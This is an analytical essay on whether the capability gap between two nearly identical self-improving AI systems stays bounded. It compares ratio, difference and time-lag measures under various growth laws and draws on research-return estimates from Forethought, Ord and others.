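# Whether two nearly identical self-improving AI systems stay within a bounded capability gap

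## The question and the ways to measure a capability gap

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) means using an AI system's own work to make that system or its successor more capable, with or without human help. The improved system then does the same work better, so each round can speed up the next. Most writing on the subject asks how fast a single system would improve. When two systems improve at once, the question becomes whether the capability gap between them stays bounded.

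Suppose there are two AI systems at two organisations with similar staff, computers and methods. On the day the systems begin to improve themselves, one (the leader) is 1% more capable than the other (the follower). Both then improve at similar rates. Some years later, is the leader still about 1% ahead, or is it twice or a million times as capable as the follower? Is there a limit, such as ten times the follower's capability, that the leader can never exceed?

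In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument concerns the gap between machines and people and does not consider a rival machine.

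In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) asked whether the leading project would get far enough ahead of its rivals to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it take over the world. His first answer depended on the length of the takeoff, his word for the rise from human-level ability to something far beyond all of humanity combined. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project almost certainly finishes before any other has started. If it lasts decades, several projects can advance together without any of them getting far enough ahead to dominate. For a takeoff of months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible.

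In a 2014 post on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that a small team could outgrow the entire world in a few weeks. He granted that better software may well make it easier to write still better software, but argued that a project gains little on everyone else if that feedback is nearly as strong outside the project as inside it. The case of two nearly identical systems is simpler because the feedback is equally strong for both by construction, so one might expect it to follow immediately that neither gains much on the other.

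It doesn't, because "equally strong" is ambiguous. If both systems grow by the same percentage in the same month, the leader's 1% lead stays 1%, and Hanson is right. But if both would grow by the same percentage at the same level of capability, and that percentage rises with the level, the leader reaches each level first and so gets the faster growth first. The gap then widens even though neither system has any private advantage. Much of the disagreement about the two systems is over which of these descriptions is closer to the truth.

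To say this precisely takes a few terms. Capability, written A, is a single positive number for how much useful cognitive work a system can do. The unit is effective compute: physical computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. A system that moves to ten times as many chips gains a factor of ten in effective compute, and so does a system whose software comes to need only a tenth of the chips for the same results. A growth law is a rule that gives a system's speed of improvement from its present capability. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes the general form as

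$$\frac{dA}{dt} = f(A)$$

and notes that economists usually take f(A) to be kA^r, where the growth exponent r decides how steeply the returns rise. The ceiling, K, is the highest capability that physics or the available resources allow. Headroom is the distance to the ceiling in factors of ten (orders of magnitude), so a system at 1 with a ceiling at 1,000 has a headroom of three.

### Three measures of the gap

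Write A_L for the leader's capability and A_F for the follower's. There are at least three reasonable ways to put a number on the distance between them:

- the absolute difference, A_L(t) − A_F(t);
- the capability ratio, A_L(t) / A_F(t);
- the time lag, which is the τ that solves A_F(t + τ) = A_L(t), or in words, how long the follower will take to get to where the leader is now.

People switch between these three measures in conversation, but the measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair of systems. In the table's first pair, both systems double in capability every year and the leader starts 1% ahead. In the second, each system's capability is the square of the number of years it has been running, and the leader started a year earlier.

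| Pair | Moment | Follower | Leader | Difference | Ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling yearly | Start | 1 | 1.01 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 5.2 days |
| Doubling yearly | Year 1 | 2 | 2.02 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 5.2 days |
| Doubling yearly | Year 10 | 1,024 | 1,034.24 | 10.24 | 1.01 | 5.2 days |
| Square of running time | Year 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 year |
| Square of running time | Year 10 | 100 | 121 | 21 | 1.21 | 1 year |

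For the doubling pair, the difference doubles every year and eventually exceeds any limit, while the ratio and the lag stay constant. After ten years the leader is ahead by ten times the capability that either system had at the start, but its lead in time is still only five days. For the other pair, the difference grows sevenfold over nine years while the ratio shrinks from 4 to 1.21, so whether those two systems are diverging or converging depends on the measure.

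The lag can also change while the ratio stays the same. Suppose cheaper chips let the doubling pair double every six months instead of every year. The ratio stays at 1.01, but the lag halves to about two and a half days.

Historical gaps are mostly measured as time lags, because dates are easy to look up and it is hard to say how many times better one country's missile programme was than another's. Bostrom estimated the lag between the leader and the nearest laggard for six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both treated as strategically important. His very approximate figures were 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellite launch, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently targeted warheads. He concluded that a lag of a few months to a few years is typical.

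A short lag doesn't guarantee a small capability gap, though. Bostrom compares the projects to two cyclists on a steep hill, one some way behind the other. When the leader crosses the top and starts down the far side, the distance between them grows, even if the second rider will do exactly the same a minute later. He also gives an example with a timeline. A project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover (the point past which the system's own work drives most of its improvement) and three more months to reach strong superintelligence, his term for a level vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect. A rival follows the identical path six months behind. The leader then reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival reaches the crossover. The lag is still six months, but it now corresponds to a larger difference in capability.

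A problem specific to the lag is that it may not exist. If the follower permanently stalls below the leader's present level, no τ solves the equation.

A claim that two systems stay "within a factor of ten" is a claim about the ratio of their capabilities. Ten is an arbitrary threshold, but there is an argument that it is roughly the right size. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2018) argues that a slight edge in foresight or reaction time does not let one system dominate another, because the work that many problems require grows polynomially or exponentially with their size, so the benefits of more computing power grow slowly. For example, if each further step of looking ahead takes ten times as much computation as the last, a tenfold advantage in computing power allows only one extra step. The paper concludes that a system needs orders of magnitude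 more computing power than any other to be safe from being outwitted. On that view, a 1.5-fold gap is close to parity, while a 1,000-fold gap could let one system dominate.

Takahashi cautions that a system that gets a temporary advantage by luck may make it permanent before the others catch up. So the ratio has to stay small at every moment, and it isn't enough for the two systems to end up level.

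### The choice of scale

All of this assumes that capability has a natural scale, and nobody has one for intelligence. Suppose three researchers measure the same two systems, one by A, another by A squared, and the third by the tenth root of A. They always agree on which system is ahead, but when the first reports a tenfold gap, the second reports a hundredfold gap and the third reports a 1.26-fold gap.

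The time lag does not change when the capability scale is relabelled. If the follower's capability in τ months equals the leader's capability today, then the squares of those capabilities are also equal, and the same goes for any other relabelling that keeps the systems in the same order. This is the lag's main advantage over the ratio, and it may be a good part of why people who compare real AI systems like to give the gap in months.

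Ord illustrates the general problem with chess. The Elo ratings of chess programs have risen roughly linearly over the years. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Measured in strength, the programs have improved exponentially. Ord doubts that either description is the correct one, and notes that progress can likewise show increasing returns on one scale and diminishing returns on another.

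The choice of scale affects a gap just as much. In the usual chess formula, 400 Elo points correspond to odds of ten to one, so a program rated 3,600 is ten times as strong as one rated 3,200. The ratio of their ratings, 1.125, is meaningless because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary, so it makes sense to subtract ratings rather than divide them. Since the Elo scale is logarithmic, a difference in ratings corresponds to a ratio of strengths. The distinction between "difference" and "ratio" therefore holds only after someone has fixed the scale.

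Scales with a maximum can be even more misleading. If one system fails at one task in 100 and another fails at one in 1,000, the second completes about ten times as many tasks between failures, but their success rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost the same. Ord uses this contrast to warn about measures that can rise to infinity while the underlying ability only approaches perfection on a narrow set of tasks. He includes the time horizon published by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability.

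The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, reached the same point from theory. He uses a formal measure of intelligence that runs from zero to one and averages an agent's expected performance over all possible environments. No agent can score above the maximum, so at face value intelligence cannot explode. But one could equally report 1/(1 − I) instead of the score I, which turns scores of 0.99 and 0.999 into 100 and 1,000. In his worked example, a world that consists only of chess, Hutter finds the original scale more plausible. However, he adds that among agents close to the maximum, a tiny difference in score might decide which of them survives, much as split seconds decide a race. The comparison is weak, as he admits. It runs counter to Takahashi's argument, and neither man had measurements to settle the matter. The size of a ratio is also a separate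 question from how much advantage it gives in a contest.

Effective compute is the most defensible unit because it has a true zero and its ratios have a physical meaning. Running the same software on ten times the hardware would create or close a tenfold gap. Ord describes recent models that use a similar measure, in which the labour available from AI is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency with which the AI uses it. He makes clear that such models describe an explosion of efficiency or labour and leave out growth in intelligence as such. Even unlimited effective compute might not make a system good at everything, particularly at work that has no clean automatic test of quality. Two systems could differ tenfold in effective compute and still be hard to tell apart at such work.

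### Bounded, and within a factor of ten

Saying that the gap stays bounded is a much weaker claim than saying that it stays within a factor of ten. The ratio between the two systems' capabilities is bounded if there is some finite number M that it never exceeds, and M can be 3, a million, or a one followed by forty zeros. To stay within a factor of ten, the ratio must never exceed ten.

Boundedness is also less sensitive to the choice of scale. If the ratio of A never exceeds M, then the ratio of A squared never exceeds M squared, which is larger but still finite, so any fixed power of A gives the same verdict. The number ten has no such protection. (Even boundedness fails under harsher changes. Relabel the doubling pair by e to the power A, which is the kind of step that leads from an Elo rating back to a strength, and its ratio passes 28,000 in year 10 and keeps going.)

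A ceiling makes the ratio bounded almost for free. The leader can never rise above K. The follower, provided that it never gets worse, can never fall below the capability it started with. At every moment, then,

$$\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} \le \frac{K}{A_F(0)}$$

This requires only that some ceiling exists, without assuming a growth law or that the two systems resemble each other. Ord lists several candidate ceilings, from the limits of intelligence itself down to those of silicon chips, neural networks and available training data. He adds that an intelligence explosion may stall well below the highest of them.

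This bound is weak when the follower starts with a lot of headroom, because the right-hand side is ten raised to the power of that headroom. With six orders of magnitude of headroom, it guarantees only that the leader will never be more than a million times as capable as the follower. The ceiling alone keeps the ratio within ten only if the follower starts within a factor of ten of the ceiling, in which case neither system can grow more than tenfold. With more headroom, a limit of ten has to come from the shape of the growth law, the size of the initial difference, or something that links the two systems as they grow.

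## Two systems that follow the same growth law

To isolate the effect of the growth law, suppose that neither system has a ceiling, neither affects the other, and both obey dA/dt = f(A) with the same f, which is positive at every level. They differ only in their starting points, with the follower at a and the leader at b, which is slightly higher. The results below for this pair are illustrations derived here with elementary calculus, not published findings about AI. The closest published work concerns national economies and self-copying molecules.

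### The lag stays constant

At capability A a system gains f(A) per unit of time, so a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Ord adds up these small times to find how long a system takes to climb from one level to another. For the stretch between the two starting points, the sum is

$$\tau = \int_{a}^{b} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

which is how long the follower needs to reach b. At that moment the follower stands exactly where the leader stood on the first day, and it obeys the same law. It therefore repeats the leader's whole path, τ later:

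$$A_F(t+\tau) = A_L(t) \quad \text{for every } t$$

So the two starting points determine the time lag, which stays constant whatever the shape of f. For a small lead, the lag is roughly the lead divided by the starting speed, (b − a)/f(a). For the earlier pair that doubled every year, this is about five days.

This only works if a system's speed depends only on its own capability, not on the date or the other system. Both matter in the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), where two rival countries develop AI and the follower reached its present level six months after the leader did. The follower's computing power grows with calendar time, and the follower also absorbs knowledge from the leader in proportion to the gap. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because the absorbed knowledge, which accounts for 81% of its initial progress, falls toward zero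 as the gap closes. If the two systems followed identical, independent laws, catching up would take six months, the same as the original lag.

Gan also considers a pause by both countries. The capability gap stays fixed during the pause, but the follower's stock of computers keeps growing. The time the follower would need to close the gap if it secretly resumed development therefore falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

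### The test for a widening ratio

A constant lag leaves the capability ratio free to do almost anything. What decides it is the relative growth rate, f(A)/A, which is the speed of improvement as a fraction of present capability. The logarithm of the ratio changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{A_L}{A_F} = \frac{f(A_L)}{A_L} - \frac{f(A_F)}{A_F}$$

The leader is always at the higher level. If the relative growth rate rises with capability, the leader therefore grows by the larger percentage and the ratio widens. If the rate is the same at every level, the ratio stays constant, and if the rate falls with capability, the ratio narrows. (The absolute difference has a separate and much easier test. It widens whenever f itself rises with A.)

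There is another way to see this. Because the follower will be at the leader's present level in a time τ, the ratio today is simply the factor by which the follower will grow over the coming lag:

$$\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} = \frac{A_F(t+\tau)}{A_F(t)}$$

If the follower is five days behind, the leader is more than ten times as capable only when the follower will grow more than tenfold in the next five days. So whether the gap ever exceeds a factor of ten depends on whether growth under this law ever gets that fast.

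### Power laws

For the law dA/dt = kA^r, the relative growth rate is kA^(r−1), and the test gives different results for r < 1 and r > 1.

When r is below 1, the relative growth rate falls as capability rises. The solution is

$$A(t) = \left[A(0)^{1-r} + (1-r)kt\right]^{\frac{1}{1-r}}$$

The starting capability is a fixed term inside the bracket, while the term next to it grows forever, so the ratio tends to 1 even if one system starts far ahead. If r = ½ and k = 2, the square root of capability rises by one each year. A leader that starts at 10 and a follower that starts at 1 then reach 173 and 121 after ten years, a ratio of 1.43, and after a century the ratio is 1.04. But the difference between them grows from 9 to 52 over the first ten years.

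Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the same solution for populations of molecules that copy themselves without interacting. They show that when r is below 1, each type's eventual share of the population depends on its growth constant k, not on its initial share. If the constants are equal, all shares end up equal. Biologists call this "survival of everybody".

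Power laws probably exaggerate how readily a lagging system catches up. When r is below 1, the relative growth rate rises towards infinity as A shrinks to zero, so a system can never be too far behind to recover. *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators* (Kovács, Barabás and colleagues, 2026) models self-copying molecules whose growth slows because finished copies stick together in pairs, and paired strands cannot copy. In the model, a type that is still rare grows at an ordinary exponential rate, and only a limited number of types can coexist. The molecules compete for resources and the two AI systems here do not, but a growth law for AI could have the same shape, with r close to 1 at low capability and well below 1 at high capability. The ratio between the two systems' capabilities would then hold steady for a while and narrow only later.

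When r = 1, growth is exponential and the relative growth rate is k at every level, so the ratio stays at b/a.

When r is above 1, the relative growth rate rises with capability and the solution runs into a vertical asymptote, a date by which capability has passed every finite level. The time from the start to that date is

$$t^{*} = \frac{A(0)^{1-r}}{(r-1)k}$$

At r = 2 this time is 1/(kA(0)). *Nonequilibrium Entropic Bounds for Darwinian Replicators* (Piñero and Solé, 2018) gives the same formula for molecules that copy themselves only when two of them come together. The system that starts with higher capability has an earlier asymptote, and the two asymptotes are exactly one lag apart. As the leader approaches its asymptote, the follower's capability is still finite, so the ratio between them grows without limit. Biologists call this case "survival of the common" because whichever type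 is more numerous at the start takes over.

The nearest precedent for the two AI systems is an essay about countries, Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.) If the economy of the United States is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow at the same exponential rate, it stays eight times the size. The essay then gives every country the same hyperbolic equation,

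$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

which is the solution for r = 2 with output Y in place of capability, and the larger economy becomes an ever larger share of the total. Carried to the end, the equation is brutal to a small country. By the time the larger of two economies with an eightfold gap reaches its asymptote, the smaller one has grown by only a seventh.

Forethought presents the essay as speculative and raises a serious objection to it. Countries trade, so the relevant unit is a trading bloc, and each member's growth depends on the whole bloc's output. Countries also copy each other's technology, which the essay describes as the more convincing objection. Trade and copying both violate the assumption of no interaction, but neither affects the arithmetic for isolated systems.

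### A 1% lead at r = 2

Let r = 2 and k = 1, with time in years, and start the follower at 1.00 and the leader at 1.01. Their initial pace, if it stayed the same, would double them about every eight months. Under this law the reciprocal of capability, 1/A, falls at a steady rate of 1 per year for both systems. The gap between the two reciprocals therefore never changes. It starts at 1/1.00 − 1/1.01 = 0.0099, which is also the lag in years, about 3.6 days. Multiplying through by the leader's capability gives

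$$\frac{A_L}{A_F} = 1 + 0.0099\,A_L$$

| Time left until the leader's asymptote | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 362 days (the start) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 37 days | 10 | 9.1 | 1.10 |
| 3.7 days | 100 | 50.2 | 1.99 |
| 9.6 hours | 909 | 90.9 | 10 |
| 53 minutes | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 32 seconds | 1,000,000 | 101 | 9,902 |

The two systems stay close for most of the year. Five weeks before the leader reaches its asymptote, both have improved about ninefold or tenfold, and the leader is 10% ahead. The follower reaches its own asymptote 3.6 days after the leader. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's reaches 2 when the leader's remaining time equals this lag, and 10 when it is a ninth of the lag. When the leader reaches its asymptote, the follower's capability is 101.

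A smaller initial lead delays this, and only an exact tie prevents it. If the leader starts 0.1% ahead, the ratio reaches ten when the leader is at about 9,000 instead of 909. Each tenfold cut in the initial lead lets both systems grow by roughly one more order of magnitude before the gap becomes large.

The exponent matters much more than the size of the lead. Keep the 1% lead and change r, and the leader's capability at the moment the ratio reaches ten is

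- about 71 at r = 3;
- 909 at r = 2;
- about 190,000 at r = 1.5;
- about 10^24 at r = 1.1.

The gap is mathematically unbounded in all four cases. But at r = 1.1 the systems have to improve by 24 orders of magnitude before the leader is ten times as capable as the other, and a physical ceiling could easily stop them first. Telling such cases apart would require a precise measurement of the exponent, and Ord warns that the available measures of capability are rough and noisy.

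### Acceleration without an asymptote

With power laws, any growth faster than exponential leads to an asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of power laws. His counterexample is

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A\log A, \qquad A(t) = A(0)^{e^{t}}$$

He thinks a law like this could arise if A is the number of AI researchers at work and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of the total, for example because researchers learn a little from each other. The relative growth rate, log A, rises without limit, but so slowly that capability is finite at every date. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) also distinguishes growth that becomes infinite in finite time from growth that is faster than exponential but stays finite at every date.

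For the pair of systems, the ratio obeys the same kind of formula as capability itself:

$$\frac{A_L(t)}{A_F(t)} = \left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{e^{t}}$$

The ratio between the leader's level and the follower's grows without limit, but it is finite at any given time. Both systems must start above 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero and a system at that level would never improve. If the follower starts at 10 and the leader at 10.1, the ratio reaches ten only when the follower is at about 10^231, a number with no physical meaning. If the follower starts at 1.1, with the leader again 1% ahead, the ratio reaches ten when the follower is at about four billion. So this law can produce a tenfold gap within a conceivable range, but only if the systems start close to 1.

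The effect is easier to picture with another of Ord's examples, in which monthly growth is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. Capability then follows e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and has no asymptote. If a follower is one month behind a leader on that path, the leader starts about 5% ahead, is 3.5 times as capable after a year, and is more than ten times as capable before the end of the second year.

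The table compares the laws for a leader and a follower with the same k. The lag is constant in every row.

| Speed of improvement | Relative growth rate | Path over time | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k/A | falls | square root | shrinks | tends to 1 |
| k | falls | straight line | constant | tends to 1 |
| k√A | falls | quadratic | grows | tends to 1 |
| kA | constant | exponential | grows | constant |
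| kA log A | rises | doubly exponential | grows | no limit, finite at every date |
| kA² | rises | vertical asymptote | grows | no limit by a fixed date |

Some of these results depend on how capability is measured. In the A log A row, measuring capability by log A instead of A makes each system's growth exponential and the ratio between them constant. The asymptote in the last row remains under the same change, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does log A. Ord proves more generally that relabelling capability in this way neither creates nor removes an asymptote.

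Real improvement also comes in rounds, which the smooth equations leave out. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, and shows that if it cannot fall below some minimum, there is no asymptote however much each round adds. Suppose that in the r = 2 example each round adds A² to A and both systems finish their rounds together, again starting from 1.00 and 1.01. The ratio is 1.2 after five rounds, 4.3 after eight and 18.7 after nine, when the follower is at about 10^104. The ratio is still unbounded, but the leader is now far above 909 when the gap reaches tenfold. The lag is also no longer exactly constant, although the follower's next version always at least matches the leader's current one.

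### Growth that speeds up and then levels off

Ord finds it plausible that self-improvement would go through phases. Growth would first be exponential at the speed of human research. It would then accelerate as AI takes over the work and generation times fall, and become exponential again, at a faster rate, once they can fall no further. He expects a plateau after that. Even without a ceiling on capability, the ratio between the two systems' capabilities would have a limit, which is easy to calculate.

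While growth is exponential at a rate g, a lag of τ corresponds to a ratio of e^(gτ). The lag stays the same throughout. If the growth rate ends up G times as high as it began, the ratio therefore goes from b/a to

$$\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{G}$$

and never exceeds it. A 1% lead becomes 10.5% if growth speeds up tenfold, and a factor of 2.7 if it speeds up a hundredfold. To turn 1% into a factor of ten, growth has to speed up 231-fold. For systems that began by doubling every year, that means doubling every 38 hours.

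Larger initial leads become tenfold after a much smaller rise in the percentage growth rate. A 10% lead becomes tenfold when that rate rises 24-fold, while a twofold lead does so when it rises only 3.3-fold. Two nearly identical systems are still guaranteed to stay within a factor of ten of each other, and the only requirement is a limit on how much the percentage growth rate can rise.

### Two common claims

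As the doubling pair showed, exponential self-improvement widens the difference in capability between the leader and its rival but leaves the ratio constant. The common claim that the leader pulls away is therefore true only of the difference. If both systems double in capability every year and one has a six-month head start, it is always about 1.4 times as capable as the other.

Arguments for a runaway leader therefore depend on growth that accelerates or is already extremely fast. On the discussion site LessWrong, a reader commenting on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* claims that even a small nation with a head start of years, or maybe months, in an intelligence explosion could outgrow everyone else, provided the others neither attack it nor cut off its trade. For a six-month head start to give a 100-fold lead, capability has to double about every 27 days. The claim may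 be right, but it depends on growth being that fast, not just exponential. Ord's own remark that self-improvement would widen the gap to a rival a few months behind also depends on growth speeding up, as in Bostrom's comparison with the two cyclists.

The opposite claim is that two systems with equal starts and the same growth law must stay within a bounded ratio. If the starts are exactly equal, the ratio is always 1. If they are only nearly equal, the claim holds when r is at or below 1, because the ratio never rises above its initial value. It is false when r is above 1, as the 1% example shows.

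The capability ratio can exceed ten without either system's capability becoming infinite. In the r = 2 example, the ratio reaches ten when the leader is at 909, so the law has to hold for just under three orders of magnitude of growth, and the follower has by then improved only 91-fold. The claim that the ratio is unbounded is open to the objection that it relies on an infinity no real system will reach. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability literally to become infinite.

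## Which growth law self-improvement follows

For two isolated systems, a small lead grows in ratio if the growth exponent r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1. Nobody has measured r for AI systems that improve themselves, because people still direct most AI research. The available estimates come from an equation economists use for human research, with AI systems replacing the researchers.

### The research equation

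The equation goes back to the economist Charles Jones, who used it in 1995 to model how the stock of ideas grows. Applied to AI software, it is

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} S^{1-\beta}$$

where S is software efficiency, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ measures duplicated effort. If λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress per month. If λ = 0.6, they make only about 1.5 times as much, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as software improves. If β = 0.25 and the staff stays the same, each doubling of S lowers the percentage growth rate by 16%. Whenever β is above zero, a fixed staff improves software more slowly than exponentially.

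A staff of AI systems doesn't stay fixed, though. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Ord writes this as L = CS, where C is the computing power given over to research. Substituting it into the equation gives

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} S^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

which is the power law from before, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of software enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the speed of research by 2^λ, and also uses up easy ideas, which divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. If C is fixed and equal for both systems, the ratio between them widens when λ exceeds β.

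The switch from human to AI researchers is gradual, so r should change along the way. If human and AI labour add together, the number of people is constant, and AI supplies a share s of the total at a given moment, then r = 1 + sλ − β at that moment. The gap narrows when s is near zero and begins to widen only when s exceeds β/λ. If β is larger than λ, the gap never widens, even with full automation.

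Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example to show how the two exponents work against each other. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, then 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. In the notation above, λ is 1 in both, β is 1.58 in the first and 0.58 in the second, and r is 0.42 and 1.42 respectively.

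### Estimates from past software research

We can compare the two exponents by counting how many times software efficiency doubled in the past each time cumulative research effort doubled. In the long run this number, the return to research, equals λ/β. (Forethought calls it r, but it is not the growth exponent.) The return exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so we can use it to tell whether the gap widens.

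It doesn't tell us how quickly. The conversion is

$$r = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{\text{return}}\right)$$

so a return of 1.4 means r = 1.29 if λ is 1, but r = 1.09 if λ is 0.3. For a leader that starts 1% ahead, that is a huge difference. In the first case the ratio reaches ten after about 9 orders of magnitude of growth, and in the second after about 28.

The best data in Forethought's report come from image recognition between 2012 and 2022. The research group Epoch AI compared the growth in training efficiency, which doubled about every nine months, with the growth in the number of researchers in the field. It ran similar analyses for four other kinds of software:

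| Field | Estimated return to research |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in the use of data | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The number of researchers is a crude measure of research effort, since their average quality may have changed. Even for image recognition, the range extends below 1. Forethought then raises the estimate to between 1 and 4, because efficiency data don't include new capabilities or many improvements made after a model's main training run. It lowers this to roughly 0.5 to 2 for research on fixed hardware, because past researchers had ever more computers to experiment on and some of their discoveries may have depended on that.

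The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that self-improvement will yield diminishing returns. He points out that ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole research process, and that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance.

His first point is right, but the equation already includes it as β, so it doesn't settle the question. Computer chips are the standard example of a technology that needs ever more researchers to keep improving at the same pace. Yet Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, or five times for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022. Those figures may be too high, but returns can diminish for decades and still be far above 1. The argument about linear gains is also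 weaker than it looks, because whether a gain is linear depends on the scale used to measure it, as with the Elo ratings of chess programs.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If more AI researchers share the same hardware, each has fewer chips for experiments. Forethought replies that they could run smaller experiments and extrapolate, and that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from training runs with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. These replies are reasonable, but they show only that the bottleneck might be weak. Forethought's own range for fixed hardware includes plenty of values for which Thorstad would be right.

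### A jump in speed and a four-month lag

A sequel, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), simulates progress after AI has fully automated AI research, with computing power held constant. It adds experiments as a second input alongside labour and weights labour by an exponent α, so the growth exponent r becomes 1 + λα − β. The median values of α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25 give r = 1.05.

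Forethought reaches the median return behind this, 1.2, by adjusting the 1.4 for image recognition. It doubles the 1.4 to account for improved capabilities and raises it again, to about 4, for improvements after training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments stops growing, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer try out ideas on ever larger machines, and to 1.2 because some of the easy ideas will be gone by 2030. Several of these adjustments are little more than guesses, and the simulations draw the return from a wide range, 0.4 to 3.6.

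With r at 1.05, a leader that starts 1% ahead must improve by about 48 orders of magnitude before its lead becomes tenfold. Even in the simulations' most explosive combination of values, where r = 1.43, the leader must improve about a millionfold to get that far ahead. These figures overstate how much the lead grows, because they keep r constant, whereas the simulations lower it steadily as software approaches its limits. So if "nearly identical" means 1% apart, and the exponent alone drives the gap, two systems would probably stay close for a very long time.

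Besides the exponent, the gap also depends on the immediate speedup from fully automating AI research. In Forethought's scenario, full automation replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. This immediately speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. The leader gets this speedup first, and the follower gets it one lag later.

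Forethought summarises the simulations by how much progress they compress into a short time, measured in years of AI progress at the recent pace:

| Progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

The last column applies to two systems that are four months apart. If both follow the same growth law, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's equals the factor by which the follower will grow over the next four months. Effective compute for AI development has recently risen about tenfold a year, so three years' worth of progress is a factor of 1,000. If both systems independently follow the same simulated path, the leader therefore has about a 40% chance of being at least 1,000 times as capable as the follower at some point.

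A tenfold gap needs much less. If half of recent progress came from software, as Forethought assumes, software alone has raised effective compute by a factor of about 3.2 a year. With a sixfold speed-up, it would raise effective compute by a factor of about 1,000 a year, or ten in four months. A steady speed-up of that size would be enough for a tenfold gap even at r = 1, where growth doesn't accelerate after the initial jump.

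At the recent pace, a four-month lag is already a ratio of 2.2, while a 1% lead equals a lag of less than two days. Two systems four months apart are therefore too different to count as nearly identical here. Forethought warns against trusting its exact numbers, and the calculation for two systems also assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. I put less weight on the 40% than on the size of the speed-up needed for a tenfold gap. That speed-up is well within the range Forethought considers plausible.

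### How strong the feedback is now

Forethought's estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask instead whether today's feedback would already sustain an acceleration if the number of people and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Their test is whether the percentage growth rate of algorithmic efficiency rises with its level, which is the condition r > 1 in other words. It holds if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

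- the return to research, which they set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI, for which they have almost no direct evidence;
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency, which they put at 6.5.

The last figure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and means that a tenfold gain in efficiency adds about 15 points. With the other two values fixed, the condition is that each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

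A rough comparison uses the 16 points between two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive, which is 9% per point when compounded over 16 points. On these figures, the feedback has a bit less than 60% of the strength it needs, r is below 1, and the gap between two isolated systems would narrow in ratio.

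Cunningham and colleagues think the factor of four is very likely an overestimate, which would make the feedback even weaker. But they find ample evidence that the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

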